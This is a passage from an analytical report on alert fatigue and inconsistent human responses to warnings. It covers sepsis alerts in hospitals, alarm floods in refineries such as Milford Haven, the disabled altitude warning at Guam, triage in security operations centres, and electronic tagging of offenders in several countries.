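Hospitals increasingly use alerts that predict a problem before a doctor has recognised it. Many concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. The software calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Clinicians who receive a sepsis alert have to look for something that may not yet be visible, whereas a drug-interaction alert refers to two known medicines.

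Early results for sepsis prediction software were poor. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of health records, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Per 1,000 stays, the model would have flagged about 180 patients, of whom about 22 had sepsis, and missed another 44 with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients for each true case, and would still have had to find two-thirds of all cases without the model's help. The study tested the version then in use, so its results may not apply to current models.

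In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at five American hospitals. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) had flagged all of these patients before anyone gave them antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than in the other cases, after adjustment for differences between the patients. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts, according to a companion paper, which is a much better response than most drug alerts get.

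Those results suggest that ignoring or postponing a good alert leads to more deaths, but the hospitals did not assign prompt responses at random. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious or the shift is quiet, and either could improve the patient's chances of survival regardless of the alert.

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2025). Forty-five wards in five hospitals, with about 60,000 patients in total, switched from silent to visible alerts in random order. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15 percent lower, in relative terms, when staff could see the alerts. The alerts used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, and about 15 percent of patients in the visible-alert group set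 one off. The trial shows that clinicians can respond usefully to a frequent alert, at least while a hospital is actively introducing it.

The evidence is much less clear on whether clinicians keep responding to alerts. Four of the reviews that Ray and colleagues examined focused on sepsis alerts or monitoring. Three reported only accuracy measures, such as sensitivity and positive predictive value. The fourth covered 30 articles on machine-learning systems for sepsis and reported how often clinicians accepted the alerts. None of the four reported how often clinicians were wrong to dismiss an alert.

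## What has happened in control rooms and security centres?

The worst alarm problems in industrial control rooms occur when one fault sets off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Security analysts instead face false alarms constantly. People sometimes turn off a troublesome warning system, as the FAA did on Guam before a plane crash there in 1997.

### How one fault becomes hundreds of alarms

A refinery's vessels, pumps and pipes are connected, so a fault in one part soon disturbs the others. If a valve closes by accident, the flow into a reactor drops, which triggers an alarm. The reactor then shuts down, which triggers several more, and the equipment it feeds begins to run short of material. Engineers call this burst of alarms an alarm flood.

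Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing to achieve the expected risk reduction* reprints a fictional account of an alarm flood that Bransby and Jenkinson based on real events from their research for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). An operator called Reg gets more than 30 alarms a minute for 20 minutes. He keeps silencing the noise but is too busy trying to keep the plant running to open the alarm list. When he opens it after half an hour, it is eight pages long and over half of the alarms are marked high priority. He skims it and misses an alarm for a high level in a tank, in the middle of the fifth page. Soon afterwards, gas escapes and ignites.

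Most of Reg's alarms could have been true. The flow was low, and the reactor had shut down. An alarm flood can therefore have a positive predictive value close to 100 percent, and a more accurate detector would hardly help. Reg needed to know which few alarms required him to do something he wasn't already doing.

Priority labels are supposed to show operators which alarm to answer first, but they fail if too many alarms have the top priority. Foord describes a gas platform in the Mediterranean with 6,000 alarms, 3,000 of them top priority. Its operators said that the labels gave them no help in choosing. Systems have so many alarms partly because alarms have become easier to add. On an old control panel, each one needed its own light, wiring and space, but on a computerised system an engineer can add one by typing in a limit.

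### The explosion at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an explosion wrecked part of Texaco and Gulf's jointly owned refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A control valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it overflowed into the pipework leading to the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas. The pipework broke, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded. Repairs cost about £48 million.

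According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff at Milford Haven faced "a barrage of alarms" for five hours before the explosion. The official investigation found that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally and spent only ten seconds reading each, they would have read fewer than half, with no time left to act on any. British guidance now advises fewer than ten alarms per operator in the ten minutes after a major upset. At the Milford Haven rate, each operator's equal share would have been about 125 in ten minutes.

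The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control panel's graphics also gave no overview of the process. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to work out what was wrong, but the display would still have shown the closed valve as open.

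The operators may have taken every alarm seriously and still been unable to keep up, so this is not a clear case of people learning to distrust alarms. Unlike distrust, such overload can affect someone on their first day.

The explosion changed how industry manages alarms. Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm systems in the chemical and power industries for HSE and found similar problems at many other sites. Their work became the main basis for EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. According to Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015), HSE told plants that its inspectors might look for evidence that the plants followed the guide or something equally effective. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009, and later an international one, IEC 62682. The guide is still in use, and its fourth edition, *Alarm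 Systems*, came out in 2024.

Practice has changed more slowly. Almost 20 years after the explosion, Foord wrote that many process plants, offshore platforms and terminals still had more alarms than the guide advised. When he asked companies whether they trained operators for a flood of alarms, they almost always said no. This is a consultant's experience, not a survey, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

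### Operators disagree even when they have time

Atkinson tested whether operators agree about alarms that arrive at an ordinary pace. Qualified operators from one British plant worked through a training exercise of about 90 minutes on a realistic simulator, with two to four alarms every ten minutes. They rated each alarm as requiring action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one exercise, and six rated 23 in another.

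In the exercises, the operators received the same alarms in the same order and context, but they barely agreed about them. Atkinson measured their agreement as 0.175 and 0.196 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. All 13 operators said one alarm required action. For another, two said it required action, three said it required a check, three said it was worth noting and five said it was of little use.

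Atkinson mainly concludes that the questionnaire is unreliable, though companies had used it for nearly two decades to judge their alarm systems. Some of the disagreement may come from vague categories, because an operator can check an alarm and then act on it. The ratings don't show what the operators did. But if two operators disagree this much about which alarms are useful, they will probably attend to different ones when too many arrive at once to handle them all.

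### The disabled altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 flew into a hill while approaching the airport on Guam. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* records that 228 of the 254 people on board died. The radio beam that normally guides pilots down at the right angle was out of service, so the crew had to descend in stages. The captain did not brief or fly this approach properly, and the other two crew members did not catch his errors.

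The air traffic controllers' radar at Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning system, software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is dangerously low. The system had given many nuisance warnings, so the FAA had turned off its warnings for all aircraft within 54 nautical miles of the radar, an area that included the airport and the hill.

The NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, named the crew's failures as the probable cause of the crash. It cited the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training and the FAA's poor management of the system. The investigators found that a working system could have prompted the controllers to warn the crew in time to avoid the crash (FAA, *KAL801 Findings*, 2022).

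That outcome wasn't certain. A controller would have had to notice the alert and pass it to the tower, the tower to radio the crew, and the crew to act. If years of nuisance warnings had taught the controllers to ignore the system, they might have ignored this alert too. But even if they had acted on only one alert in five, Flight 801 would have had a one-in-five chance of a warning, whereas with the system inhibited it had none.

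A controller who ignores one alert can still respond to the next, perhaps because it lasts longer or the aircraft looks wrong on the screen. Disabling the system removes that chance, which is the main difference between disabling a system and ignoring single alerts. Real dangers that would have produced ignored alerts then become misses, because the system gives no alert at all.

A disabled system also tends to stay off until someone thinks to review it, whereas a person who ignores alerts makes a new decision each time. The investigators judged the FAA's quality assurance for the warning system inadequate. Nuisance warnings distract controllers, so the FAA's decision to disable the system may have seemed reasonable at the time. But these warnings don't always make a system useless. Controllers in the 2009 study by Wickens and colleagues kept responding to conflict alerts even though about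 half were false.

Operators sometimes disable an alarm without any formal decision. Foord describes a natural gas plant where an alarm, once it had sounded, would not sound again until someone reset it by hand. Operators didn't reset alarms that irritated them, which bypassed the plant's procedure for suppressing alarms. An operator might think of this as ignoring a single alarm, but it also silenced every later warning of the same problem. Staff did much the same to the man with chest pain when they silenced all his telemetry alarms.

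### Inside a security operations centre

A security operations centre watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its detectors look for activity that breaks a rule or seems abnormal, and a central system gathers their alerts into a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes three tiers of analysts. The first tier decides which alerts deserve attention, the second investigates those, and the third searches for attacks that the detectors missed.

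One common security alert is for "impossible travel", such as a login from Seattle followed less than two hours later by a login to the same account from Moscow. A thief may have the password, or the owner may be using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer in Seattle seem to be in Moscow. The analyst looks at the number of failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood of a VPN, then dismisses the alert or escalates it to a colleague. When the analyst dismisses an alert of this kind, the detector has usually worked correctly, but the two distant logins had a harmless explanation.

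The numbers depend on the stage of the process at which they are counted. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) reports that his university's monitoring system flagged about 10,000 "notable behaviors" and raised about 100 alarms a day. Only two to four a day were real security incidents. Even if all of those triggered alarms, at least 96 percent of the alarms were false.

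The share was far lower at a larger centre whose logs the 2026 survey cites. About 0.01 percent of its daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks. An analyst who examined 100 of these alerts a day, picked at random, would on average see one true attack every 100 working days. Real analysts may see attacks more often, because software removes many alerts before anyone sees them, but they still get little practice at recognising one.

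### An experiment with 51 participants

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* tested how the share of false alarms affects people who triage impossible-travel alerts. The researchers recruited 52 people at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through email lists, the university's security office and two computer security courses. They excluded one participant who failed a check for careless clicking.

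The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, each with 50 alarms to judge. One group had 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other had 7 true and 43 false, a false alarm rate of 86 percent. All participants could consult a guide with typical travel times and advice on suspicious signs. The researchers did not tell them how accurate the detector was or, after the training, whether their decisions were right.

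| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that participants escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| All alarms judged correctly | 74% | 76% |
| Time to judge all the alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in the second and fourth rows were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that reducing false alarms to 50 percent would make analysts considerably more accurate. But the second group's lower share of true alarms among those it escalated is mostly a result of the base rate. The average scores imply that the first group wrongly escalated about 28 percent of its false alarms and the second group about 23 percent. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with its own error rates, it would have escalated between five and six of the seven true alarms and about 12 of the 43 false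 ones. Only about 31 percent of its escalations would have been true, close to the 33 percent the second group achieved.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence that more false alarms worsened people's judgment. The extra false alarms still create more work for the next tier, which would have to investigate two harmless alerts for every real one.

The extra time is harder to interpret. People may have become slower because they saw too few true alarms to learn what one looked like. Or false alarms may take longer to judge, and the second group had more of them. That would explain the whole difference only if a false alarm took about three times as long to judge as a true one. The researchers did not compare those times.

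False alarms may still cause people to miss attacks. Participants in the second group escalated an average of 69 percent of true alarms, compared with 78 percent in the first, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Each participant in the second group also saw only seven true alarms, so a single miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points. The researchers note that in an earlier study, people were worse at detecting malicious emails when 99 percent of messages were harmless, which is closer to the conditions in many centres.

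More importantly, participants had to judge every alarm, so the experiment could not measure how often people ignore alarms when they are free to do so. The session took less than an hour and involved one kind of alert and no other duties. Few participants were probably experienced analysts, although the researchers think they may have known about as much as beginners who do triage. One person in the second group escalated doubtful alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", but someone with a full queue on every shift might be less cautious.

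There is also an unexplained discrepancy between the paper and Roden's thesis, an earlier account of the same experiment. The thesis gives the higher false alarm rate as 96 percent and says that the group with this rate caught nearly all true alarms. The paper gives the rate as 86 percent, which matches the 7 true and 43 false alarms it lists, so its figures are probably more reliable.

The clearest evidence of inconsistency is the range of individual scores. Everyone in a group judged the same alarms with the same guide, but in the first group one person escalated 31 percent of the true alarms and another escalated all of them. An account thief's chance of getting past triage would therefore have depended heavily on who was on duty.

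The alerts an analyst has handled before may also affect their judgement. The paper cites an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which people practised on alerts of which either 52 or 12 percent were real threats. Both groups then judged alerts of which 32 percent were real. The group that had practised with more threats detected more of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms. Two equally able analysts could therefore treat the same alert differently because one had previously worked on a network with fewer real threats.

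### How analysts cope with false alarms

The 2026 survey draws on an interview study by Alahmadi and colleagues to describe what analysts do when they can't examine every alert. They suppress whole categories of alerts, skim the queue for those marked severe, and rely too much on the severity scores that their tools assign. Analysts also said that their decisions got worse under a constant stream of false alarms. These are their own impressions, and the interviews did not measure how many attacks they missed.

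If a centre suppresses every alert from the nightly backup, an attacker who can make an attack look like a backup will get through every time. Skimming by severity has less predictable results, because each analyst decides which low-severity alerts to open.

Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software are weaker evidence. Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts* (2026) reports a 2025 survey sponsored by Splunk, in which 13 percent of respondents worldwide said they deliberately ignored or suppressed alerts. Splunk sells tools for managing alerts, so it benefits if the problem seems serious. The 1,855 respondents were IT operations staff and engineers, not security analysts. The question also combined ignoring an alert with suppressing it, and the 13 percent is a share of people, not of alerts. Some respondents may have been reluctant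 to admit to either, and others may have suppressed only alerts they knew to be useless.

### Three different failures

| | Flood in a crisis | Steady false alarms | Disabled warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the alarms are like | Often true, but too many to read | Mostly false or harmless | There are none |
| Why a real danger gets no response | Nobody reaches that alarm in time | Someone dismisses it as another false one | Nobody receives a warning |
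| What decides which cases get attention | The alarm's place in the list and what the operator is doing | The analyst, the queue and past experience | Whether someone notices without the system |
| What the log shows afterwards | Many alarms silenced together | Separate decisions to dismiss | Nothing |

Counting ignored alerts to measure alert fatigue would miss the problem at Guam, in the last row. The count would have been zero, because controllers can't ignore alerts that the system never gives. An auditor would also need a list of every warning that someone had switched off, with the reason and the date of the last review.

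A habit that makes sense when false alarms are frequent can be dangerous in an emergency. Foord describes the first Channel Tunnel fire, in 1996, when the procedure required the operator to begin by checking that a fire alarm was not false. This check would have avoided stopping trains unnecessarily on an ordinary day, but during the fire it contributed to a significant delay before anyone told the train driver. There were also too few operators to carry out all the other steps in time. The official inquiry recommended removing the check.

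## What happens to alerts from people on electronic tags?

Officers clear many alerts from electronic tags with a phone call, leave many unanswered, and send a small share to a judge. A tag is a device, usually strapped to the ankle, that courts and prison services use to track people on bail, probation or parole. Officers may miss a real breach if they ignore an alert, or send someone to jail over a flat battery if they act on it. Their response often depends on the agency's rules, the time of day and the individual officer, as well as what the wearer did.

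### How a tag produces an alert

*AP Impact*, a 2013 Associated Press investigation by Caruso and Riccardi, described two main kinds of tag. A radio-frequency tag gives an alert when the wearer strays from a fixed place, usually home. A GPS tag works out its position from satellite signals and can track the wearer all over town. It sends its location to a central computer over the mobile phone network (*GPS monitoring alerts overwhelm probation officers*, Los Angeles Times, 2014).

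Manufacturers make most tag straps easy to cut, partly because a tag could interfere with medical equipment. They rely instead on an alert when someone stretches or cuts the strap. Each kind of alert can have a harmless or serious cause.

| Alert | Possible harmless cause | Possible serious cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lost signal | The wearer is inside a large building | The wearer has wrapped the tag in foil |
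| Low or dead battery | The wearer had nowhere to charge it | The wearer let it die to avoid tracking |
| Tampering | The strap is loose or the case has cracked | The wearer has cut the strap |
| Forbidden zone | The wearer's train passes a school | The wearer is waiting outside the school |
| Curfew | The wearer is late home from work | The wearer has gone out to commit a crime |

Many of these alerts correctly report a low battery or a lost signal, but they seldom show whether the wearer has fled or broken a condition, which is what the officer needs to know. Lost-signal alerts are especially uninformative. In 2011, California officials field-tested the model of tag worn by nearly half of the state's monitored sex offenders and found that it reported no signal 55 percent of the time. The manufacturer blamed buildings, cars and trees.

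### From an alert to an arrest

Some agencies have their own monitoring centre, some pay a company to screen alerts, and others send them straight to an officer by text or email. GBH News reported in 2020 that a Massachusetts centre with 56 employees responded to about 1,300 alerts a day from some 4,100 wearers. Staff typically phone the wearer, who may only need to charge the tag or go outside to find a signal. When a tag loses contact for longer, staff at the Illinois Office of Statewide Pretrial Services fill in a form recording when the alarm began, when contact resumed, and whether they reached the defendant, the victim or the police.

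Cook County, which includes Chicago, sends more serious cases to a judge. The Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) describes the process:

1. Probation staff decide whether the alert reflects a major violation, a device problem or an emergency.
2. If they think the violation is real, they report it to the court by the next business day.
3. A judge postpones the matter, adds conditions or issues an arrest warrant.
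4. If there is a warrant, police or sheriff's officers arrest the defendant and hold them until the case returns to court.

If staff dismiss an alert as a device problem, the judge never sees it. An alert's chance of reaching court can therefore depend heavily on the habits of the officer who handles it, as with the officers in the earlier example who answered 90 and 30 percent.

Few alerts lead to an arrest warrant, but the number of warrants may still be large. In Massachusetts the share was under 1 percent. One percent of 1,300 alerts a day would be about 4,700 warrants a year, more than the number of people wearing tags. Even 0.2 percent would be about 950 a year.

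### How many alerts each officer gets

Caruso and Riccardi asked a sample of American agencies for their alarm counts. The 21 that responded logged 256,408 alarms for 26,343 people in April 2013, or nearly ten per person. Only a few figures allow a comparison between officers.

| State, 2013 | Officers | Alerts per day | Alerts per officer per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 212 | about 500 | 2.4 |
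| Texas | 230 | 944 | 4.1 |
| Delaware | 31 | 514 | 16.6 |

These averages include days off. An officer who worked five days a week would have had about six alerts per working day in Texas and 23 in Delaware. If each took ten minutes to resolve, the alerts would take about an hour a day in Texas and nearly four in Delaware, on top of visits, reports and court appearances.

A government audit in Tennessee found that officers failed to clear or confirm 80 percent of the alerts from a sample of 68 people on GPS tags. Those people set off 11,347 alerts in ten months, or about 17 each per month. The tracking unit's officers supervised 40 people each on average, so if the sample was typical, an officer got about 22 alerts a day. With the caseload of 25 that the American Probation and Parole Association suggests, an officer would still have got about 14 a day.

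The Tennessee officers also skipped other work, such as checking that sex offenders attended compulsory counselling. The auditors found that these people got less supervision, even though the state had tagged them because it thought they needed extra.

### Five days in Colorado

Colorado's parole officers had the fewest alerts of the three states in the table, yet one of them took five days to check on a parolee, Evan Ebel, after a tamper alert in March 2013. By the time officers issued an arrest warrant, according to the authorities, Ebel had killed Nathan Leon, a computer technician who also delivered pizzas, and Tom Clements, the head of the state's Department of Corrections. Ebel died in a shootout with police in Texas, so he never stood trial.

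The Los Angeles Times reported that officers had dismissed several days of tampering and dead-battery alerts from Ebel's tag. Leon's father told the Associated Press that "technology is not going to automatically issue warrants for people."

The number of alerts doesn't explain the delay by itself. Some days may have been much busier than the average of two or three alerts, and the officer had other duties. The officer may also have learned that most tamper alerts come to nothing, but neither news report establishes why the check took so long.

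A faster check might not have saved either man, because Ebel had slipped out of the tag and it could no longer show where he was. But officers would have started looking for him days earlier. Colorado later required parole officers to respond to tamper alerts within two hours, which left less to each officer's judgment.

### The same breach under different rules

An agency's rules can make responses uneven even if every officer follows them. In 2013, state probation or parole officers in Kentucky and Ohio responded to alerts only during business hours, which wearers could learn. A 40-hour work week covers 24 percent of all hours. A person who cut off a tag at 10 on a Tuesday morning might get an immediate response, while one who did so at 6 on a Friday evening would get none until Monday.

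Some places still don't monitor electronic tags around the clock. In Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, officials announced only in October 2026 that staff had begun training for 24-hour monitoring. The announcement came after two suspects reportedly cut off their ankle monitors (Wallace, 2026, *New 24/7 monitoring going into effect for Harris County suspects*).

Orange County, Florida, received so many alerts that officials stopped all real-time notifications except those for attempts to remove a tag. Bessman Okafor, who was awaiting trial over a home invasion, then broke his curfew 53 times in a month without any response. Prosecutors alleged that during one of these breaches he shot three people and killed a 19-year-old who was due to testify against him. Okafor had pleaded not guilty when the Associated Press reported the case. Officers could not have ignored alerts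 about these breaches, because officials had switched off the notifications, as with the altitude warning at Guam.

Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, had grown wary of alerts from lost satellite signals, so they asked the monitoring company to contact them only if an alert lasted more than five minutes. They then missed 46 alerts in nine weeks from the tag of David Renz, who was facing child pornography charges. In March 2013, Renz broke the tag's strap, taped it back together and left the tag at home, still working. He then raped a 10-year-old girl and killed her mother, and later pleaded guilty to the crimes.

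A five-minute wait is reasonable for a lost signal, which often returns when the wearer leaves a building, but not for tampering, because a person can cut a strap and tape it up in less time. The filter was only part of the problem, because a later review found that officers had neither inspected Renz's equipment nor recorded his tamper alerts in his file. The few times they responded, they just told him to stop interfering with the tag.

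Other offices besides Syracuse also disregarded short alerts. A federal judge reported in April 2013 that probation officers in 12 of the 94 federal court districts routinely did so, according to the Los Angeles Times. Court officials ordered them to stop. Even if officers in one of those districts treated every defendant alike, officers in a district outside the 12 might have visited a defendant over the same three-minute tamper alert.

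### A thousand emails in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County's system produced many alerts because the probation department set it to send one whenever a wearer passed a school or park. The county had more than 4,800 of these zones, about one per square mile. About 300 people on probation set off 7,500 of these alerts a month, or about 25 each. A union official said that a ride on one metro line would set off ten.

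Until November 2013, the system also sent every alert to every officer who supervised anyone on a GPS tag. Some mornings, officers found more than 1,000 new alerts in their inboxes, most of them about other officers' cases. They routinely ignored the messages and sometimes deleted them.

The department's deputy chief said most officers tried to find and concentrate on the most serious messages. One deputy said an officer who got thousands of emails about everyone in the county would delete them all unread. If both were right, whether anyone noticed a breach depended on which officer had the case.

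One overnight log recorded 135 alerts from 65 people and no response to any of them. The office attributed one man's seven tamper alerts to a possible equipment fault. That may have been correct, but staff couldn't know without inspecting the tag.

Officers also failed to notice when tags stopped working. County auditors found more than a dozen cases in which a dead tag left the wearer untracked, once for 45 days. Like the silenced heart monitor, a dead tag can't send any alerts. The county stopped sending alerts to the whole group in November 2013, but the system still produced more than 20,000 messages a month.

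### Cook County after the train attack

Lawrence Reed was on electronic monitoring while awaiting trial in another case when he allegedly set 26-year-old Bethany MaGee on fire on a Chicago train on 17 November 2025. She survived with critical injuries, and federal prosecutors have charged Reed over the attack. A curfew alert had gone out just after noon that day, hours before the attack, according to court documents cited in ABC7 Chicago's *Family IDs woman set on fire on CTA*. CBS News' *Cook County Chief Judge announces changes to electronic monitoring program* reports that he had violated his curfew five times in the days before the attack.

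The Circuit Court of Cook County, which runs the programme, said it couldn't discuss Reed's case, but it described its procedures in *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident*. The court received about 8,500 alerts a week. Staff had 72 hours to report major violations to the prosecutor and the court, and dealt with lesser ones at the next court date.

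Staff used to send escalated alerts to the State's Attorney's Office, the county prosecutor. The court said it paused this after the office raised concerns about the number of alerts. State's Attorney Eileen O'Neill Burke disputed that her office had asked for a pause, according to Particle News' *new cook county chief judge orders urgent review of electronic monitoring program* (2025), a news digest.

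Under the rules at the time, an unauthorised absence became a major violation only after 48 hours. Staff could have reviewed the noon alert at once, assessed it correctly, and still had no duty to tell a judge that day. The attack therefore doesn't show that anyone ignored the alert out of fatigue.

The response also depended on which of two monitoring programmes a defendant was in. FOX 32 Chicago's *Loop violence puts renewed scrutiny on Cook County's troubled home monitoring program* describes a stricter one run by the sheriff, whose police tracked down people who left home without permission. The court's programme had no police to do this. It took all new participants from April 2025, so two defendants who broke this rule on the same night could face different responses because a judge had tagged one a few weeks before the other.

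In January 2026, the court cut the threshold for a major violation from 48 hours to three and promised that a judge would review each one within 24 hours, including at weekends. It needed 153 new staff and had trained 92 by early February, according to CBS News' *Cook County Chief Judge Charles Beach explains changes coming to electronic monitoring*. The new rule might not have stopped the train attack. CBS News reported that it was unclear whether Reed had been in violation for three hours by then, and even a 24-hour review could have come too late. Under the new rule, his earlier violations might have reached a judge in time if they had lasted three hours.

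By May 2026, the court classed about 240 of the 3,048 people on its programme (8 percent) as absent without leave. This includes people whose tag had a dead battery or had lost its connection, so some may have been at home. The court attributed a rise in the figure to the lower threshold, noting that the total number of alarms had not gone up. A lower threshold would raise the figure, but a steady total could also hide an increase in real absences, because low batteries are the most common violation.

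Detecting a violation early is not enough if nobody then finds the person. Prosecutors accuse Alphanso Talley of killing a Chicago police officer, John Bartholomew, in April 2026. Weeks earlier, Talley had missed two curfews and a court date, and his tag's battery had died, according to CBS News' *Judge faces scrutiny for releasing felon on electronic monitoring*. CBS News' *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL* reports that the monitoring programme had classed him as absent without leave before the shooting.

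### Serious and minor breaches in England and Wales

The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring system is not working as intended, creating public protection risks* (July 2026) found that large numbers of alerts and breach notices created a lot of work of limited value. Where officials recorded an outcome, nearly half of the cases ended in "no further action". On visits, the auditors saw that staff often treated serious and minor breaches the same way. This is as arbitrary as treating identical cases differently, because someone who is ten minutes late may get the same response as someone who stays out all night.

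The information can also arrive too late to be useful. Serco, which runs the 24-hour monitoring centre, doesn't have to give officials details of a breach until 29 to 53 hours after it happens. By then a missed curfew is over, and officials couldn't follow a rule like Colorado's two-hour one for tamper alerts.

Probation inspectors examined 180 people on tags and found that staff had raised and explored major violations in only 46 percent of relevant cases, according to LBC's *Victims 'put at risk' by major delays in fitting electronic tags* (2026). The figure doesn't show whether staff didn't do so in the rest by chance, for good reason or for lack of time.

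### When no alarm sounds in Spain

Spain uses paired devices to enforce restraining orders in cases of violence against women. They track the victim and the man a court has ordered to stay away from her, and should alert a control room called Cometa if he comes too close. El Español's *Cuentas pone en entredicho la gestión de Ana Redondo con pulseras antimaltrato* (2026) summarises a report on the system by Spain's Court of Auditors, which found "serious deficiencies" during almost all of the contract that began in 2023.

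In December 2024, Cometa's staff told officials that victims and aggressors had crossed paths without an alarm going off. More attentive staff could not have responded, because there was no alert to ignore. Two months later, the contractor admitted that sudden jumps in the recorded location were a systematic fault, and staff said the jumps happened every day on every shift. The errors did not fall significantly until June 2025.

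The warnings that people disregarded came from the staff. Staff had also reported in late 2024 that aggressors might be able to manipulate the devices. An outside audit later confirmed this, but the ministry did not order it until November 2025. EFE's *El Tribunal de Cuentas ve "graves deficiencias" en los contratos de pulseras* (2026) reports that the Court of Auditors concluded that the ministry had not supervised the contract adequately.

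The service also lost access to earlier data when a new contractor took over in 2024, and couldn't answer 123 requests from courts. Without those records, a judge may have no way to tell whether a man broke a restraining order or the alert was false.

The auditors say the faults have since been resolved. But *Los policías denuncian que los fallos en las pulseras no se han*, published by OKDIARIO, an outlet hostile to the government, reports that police say the failures continue and that judges increasingly jail defendants before trial instead of tagging them. If that is true, unreliable tags also harm defendants who would otherwise be at home.

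### When an alert harms the wearer

A false alert from a tag burdens the wearer as well as staff, even when staff handle it well, whereas a false alarm in a hospital mostly wastes a nurse's time. GBH News describes Joseph Labriola, a terminally ill 75-year-old on parole who used a wheelchair and an oxygen tank. He was in a shop when a state worker phoned to say his tag had lost its signal, and he had to wheel himself out to the car park to reconnect it.

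Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* cites a National Institute of Justice study of 5,000 people on tags. Many had to leave their work and walk around outside until the signal returned. Twenty-two percent said they had lost a job or been asked to leave one because of the tag. More diligent officers would make this harm worse, since they would phone about every lost signal.

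Brookings says that false alerts can send people on probation or parole back to jail, though it doesn't name anyone this has happened to. The head of the Massachusetts programme said in a 2018 training video that dead batteries were the most common reason for warrants, in his state and across the country. Wearers in Massachusetts have to sit by a socket for at least two hours a day to charge their tags, which is hard for people without a home.

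Suppose two people charge their tags properly, but both batteries fail overnight. One officer phones in the morning, hears what happened and orders a replacement. The other can't reach the wearer and reports a violation, and a judge issues a warrant. Cook County's definition of absence without leave includes a depleted battery, so it would cover both wearers, and the second officer would not be breaking a rule. Joseph Bennett was awaiting a retrial in Massachusetts after a judge vacated his murder conviction. He got a call about his tag almost every week, and told GBH News he feared he could "go back to jail just because it is buzzing".

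Judges can find it hard to tell a device fault from a breach. OKDIARIO's *Igualdad registra «más de 50 roturas y manipulaciones» de la pulsera* describes a man accused of domestic abuse whose device logged about 100 incidents between March 2024 and January 2025, more than half of them recorded as breakages or tampering. His lawyers said nearly all the incidents were accidental, but the judge rejected technical defects as the explanation and jailed him before trial.

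The man's incidents happened during the period for which the auditors criticised the devices. But a location error can't break a strap, so the judge may well have been right. The ministry told the auditors that 6,795 aggressors' devices had broken, compared with 233 victims' devices. Victims have little reason to break theirs, so the gap suggests that many aggressors broke theirs on purpose, although a device worn on the ankle all day may also break more easily.

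### Which mistakes reach the news

Most of the cases in this record became known because someone died or was badly hurt. A killing after an ignored alert has a named victim, a police investigation and often an official review. Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke called the 2026 killing of a Chicago transit janitor the latest sign that the county's monitoring was broken, according to CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof* (2026). Someone who spends a weekend in jail because of a flat battery may never appear in a newspaper, so the lack of such stories is poor evidence that these jailings are rare.

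The killings are also a poor guide to how dangerous a typical ignored alert is. At the April 2013 rate, the 21 agencies alone would log about three million alarms a year, very few of which could have preceded a killing. Supporters of monitoring told the Associated Press that many of the accused would have been free on bail or parole anyway, and would have been harder to watch without a tag.

Publicity tends to push agencies towards stricter rules, as in Colorado and Cook County, but courts sometimes limit the use of tags. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the state could no longer automatically require sex offenders to wear GPS tags, in a case brought by a man who had received hundreds of calls about lost signals. In 2020 it also restricted GPS tagging of people awaiting trial, citing the "severe intrusion" of having to find a charger or walk around outside for a signal.

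Many authorities lack the records needed to show how often each mistake occurs. Professional Security's *Electronic monitoring inefficiencies* (2026) reports that the National Audit Office could not establish how many tag breaches in England and Wales lead to enforcement action. Without that number, nobody can work out what share of the enforcement was justified, or how many serious breaches officials let pass.

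## Do judges respond inconsistently to algorithmic risk warnings?

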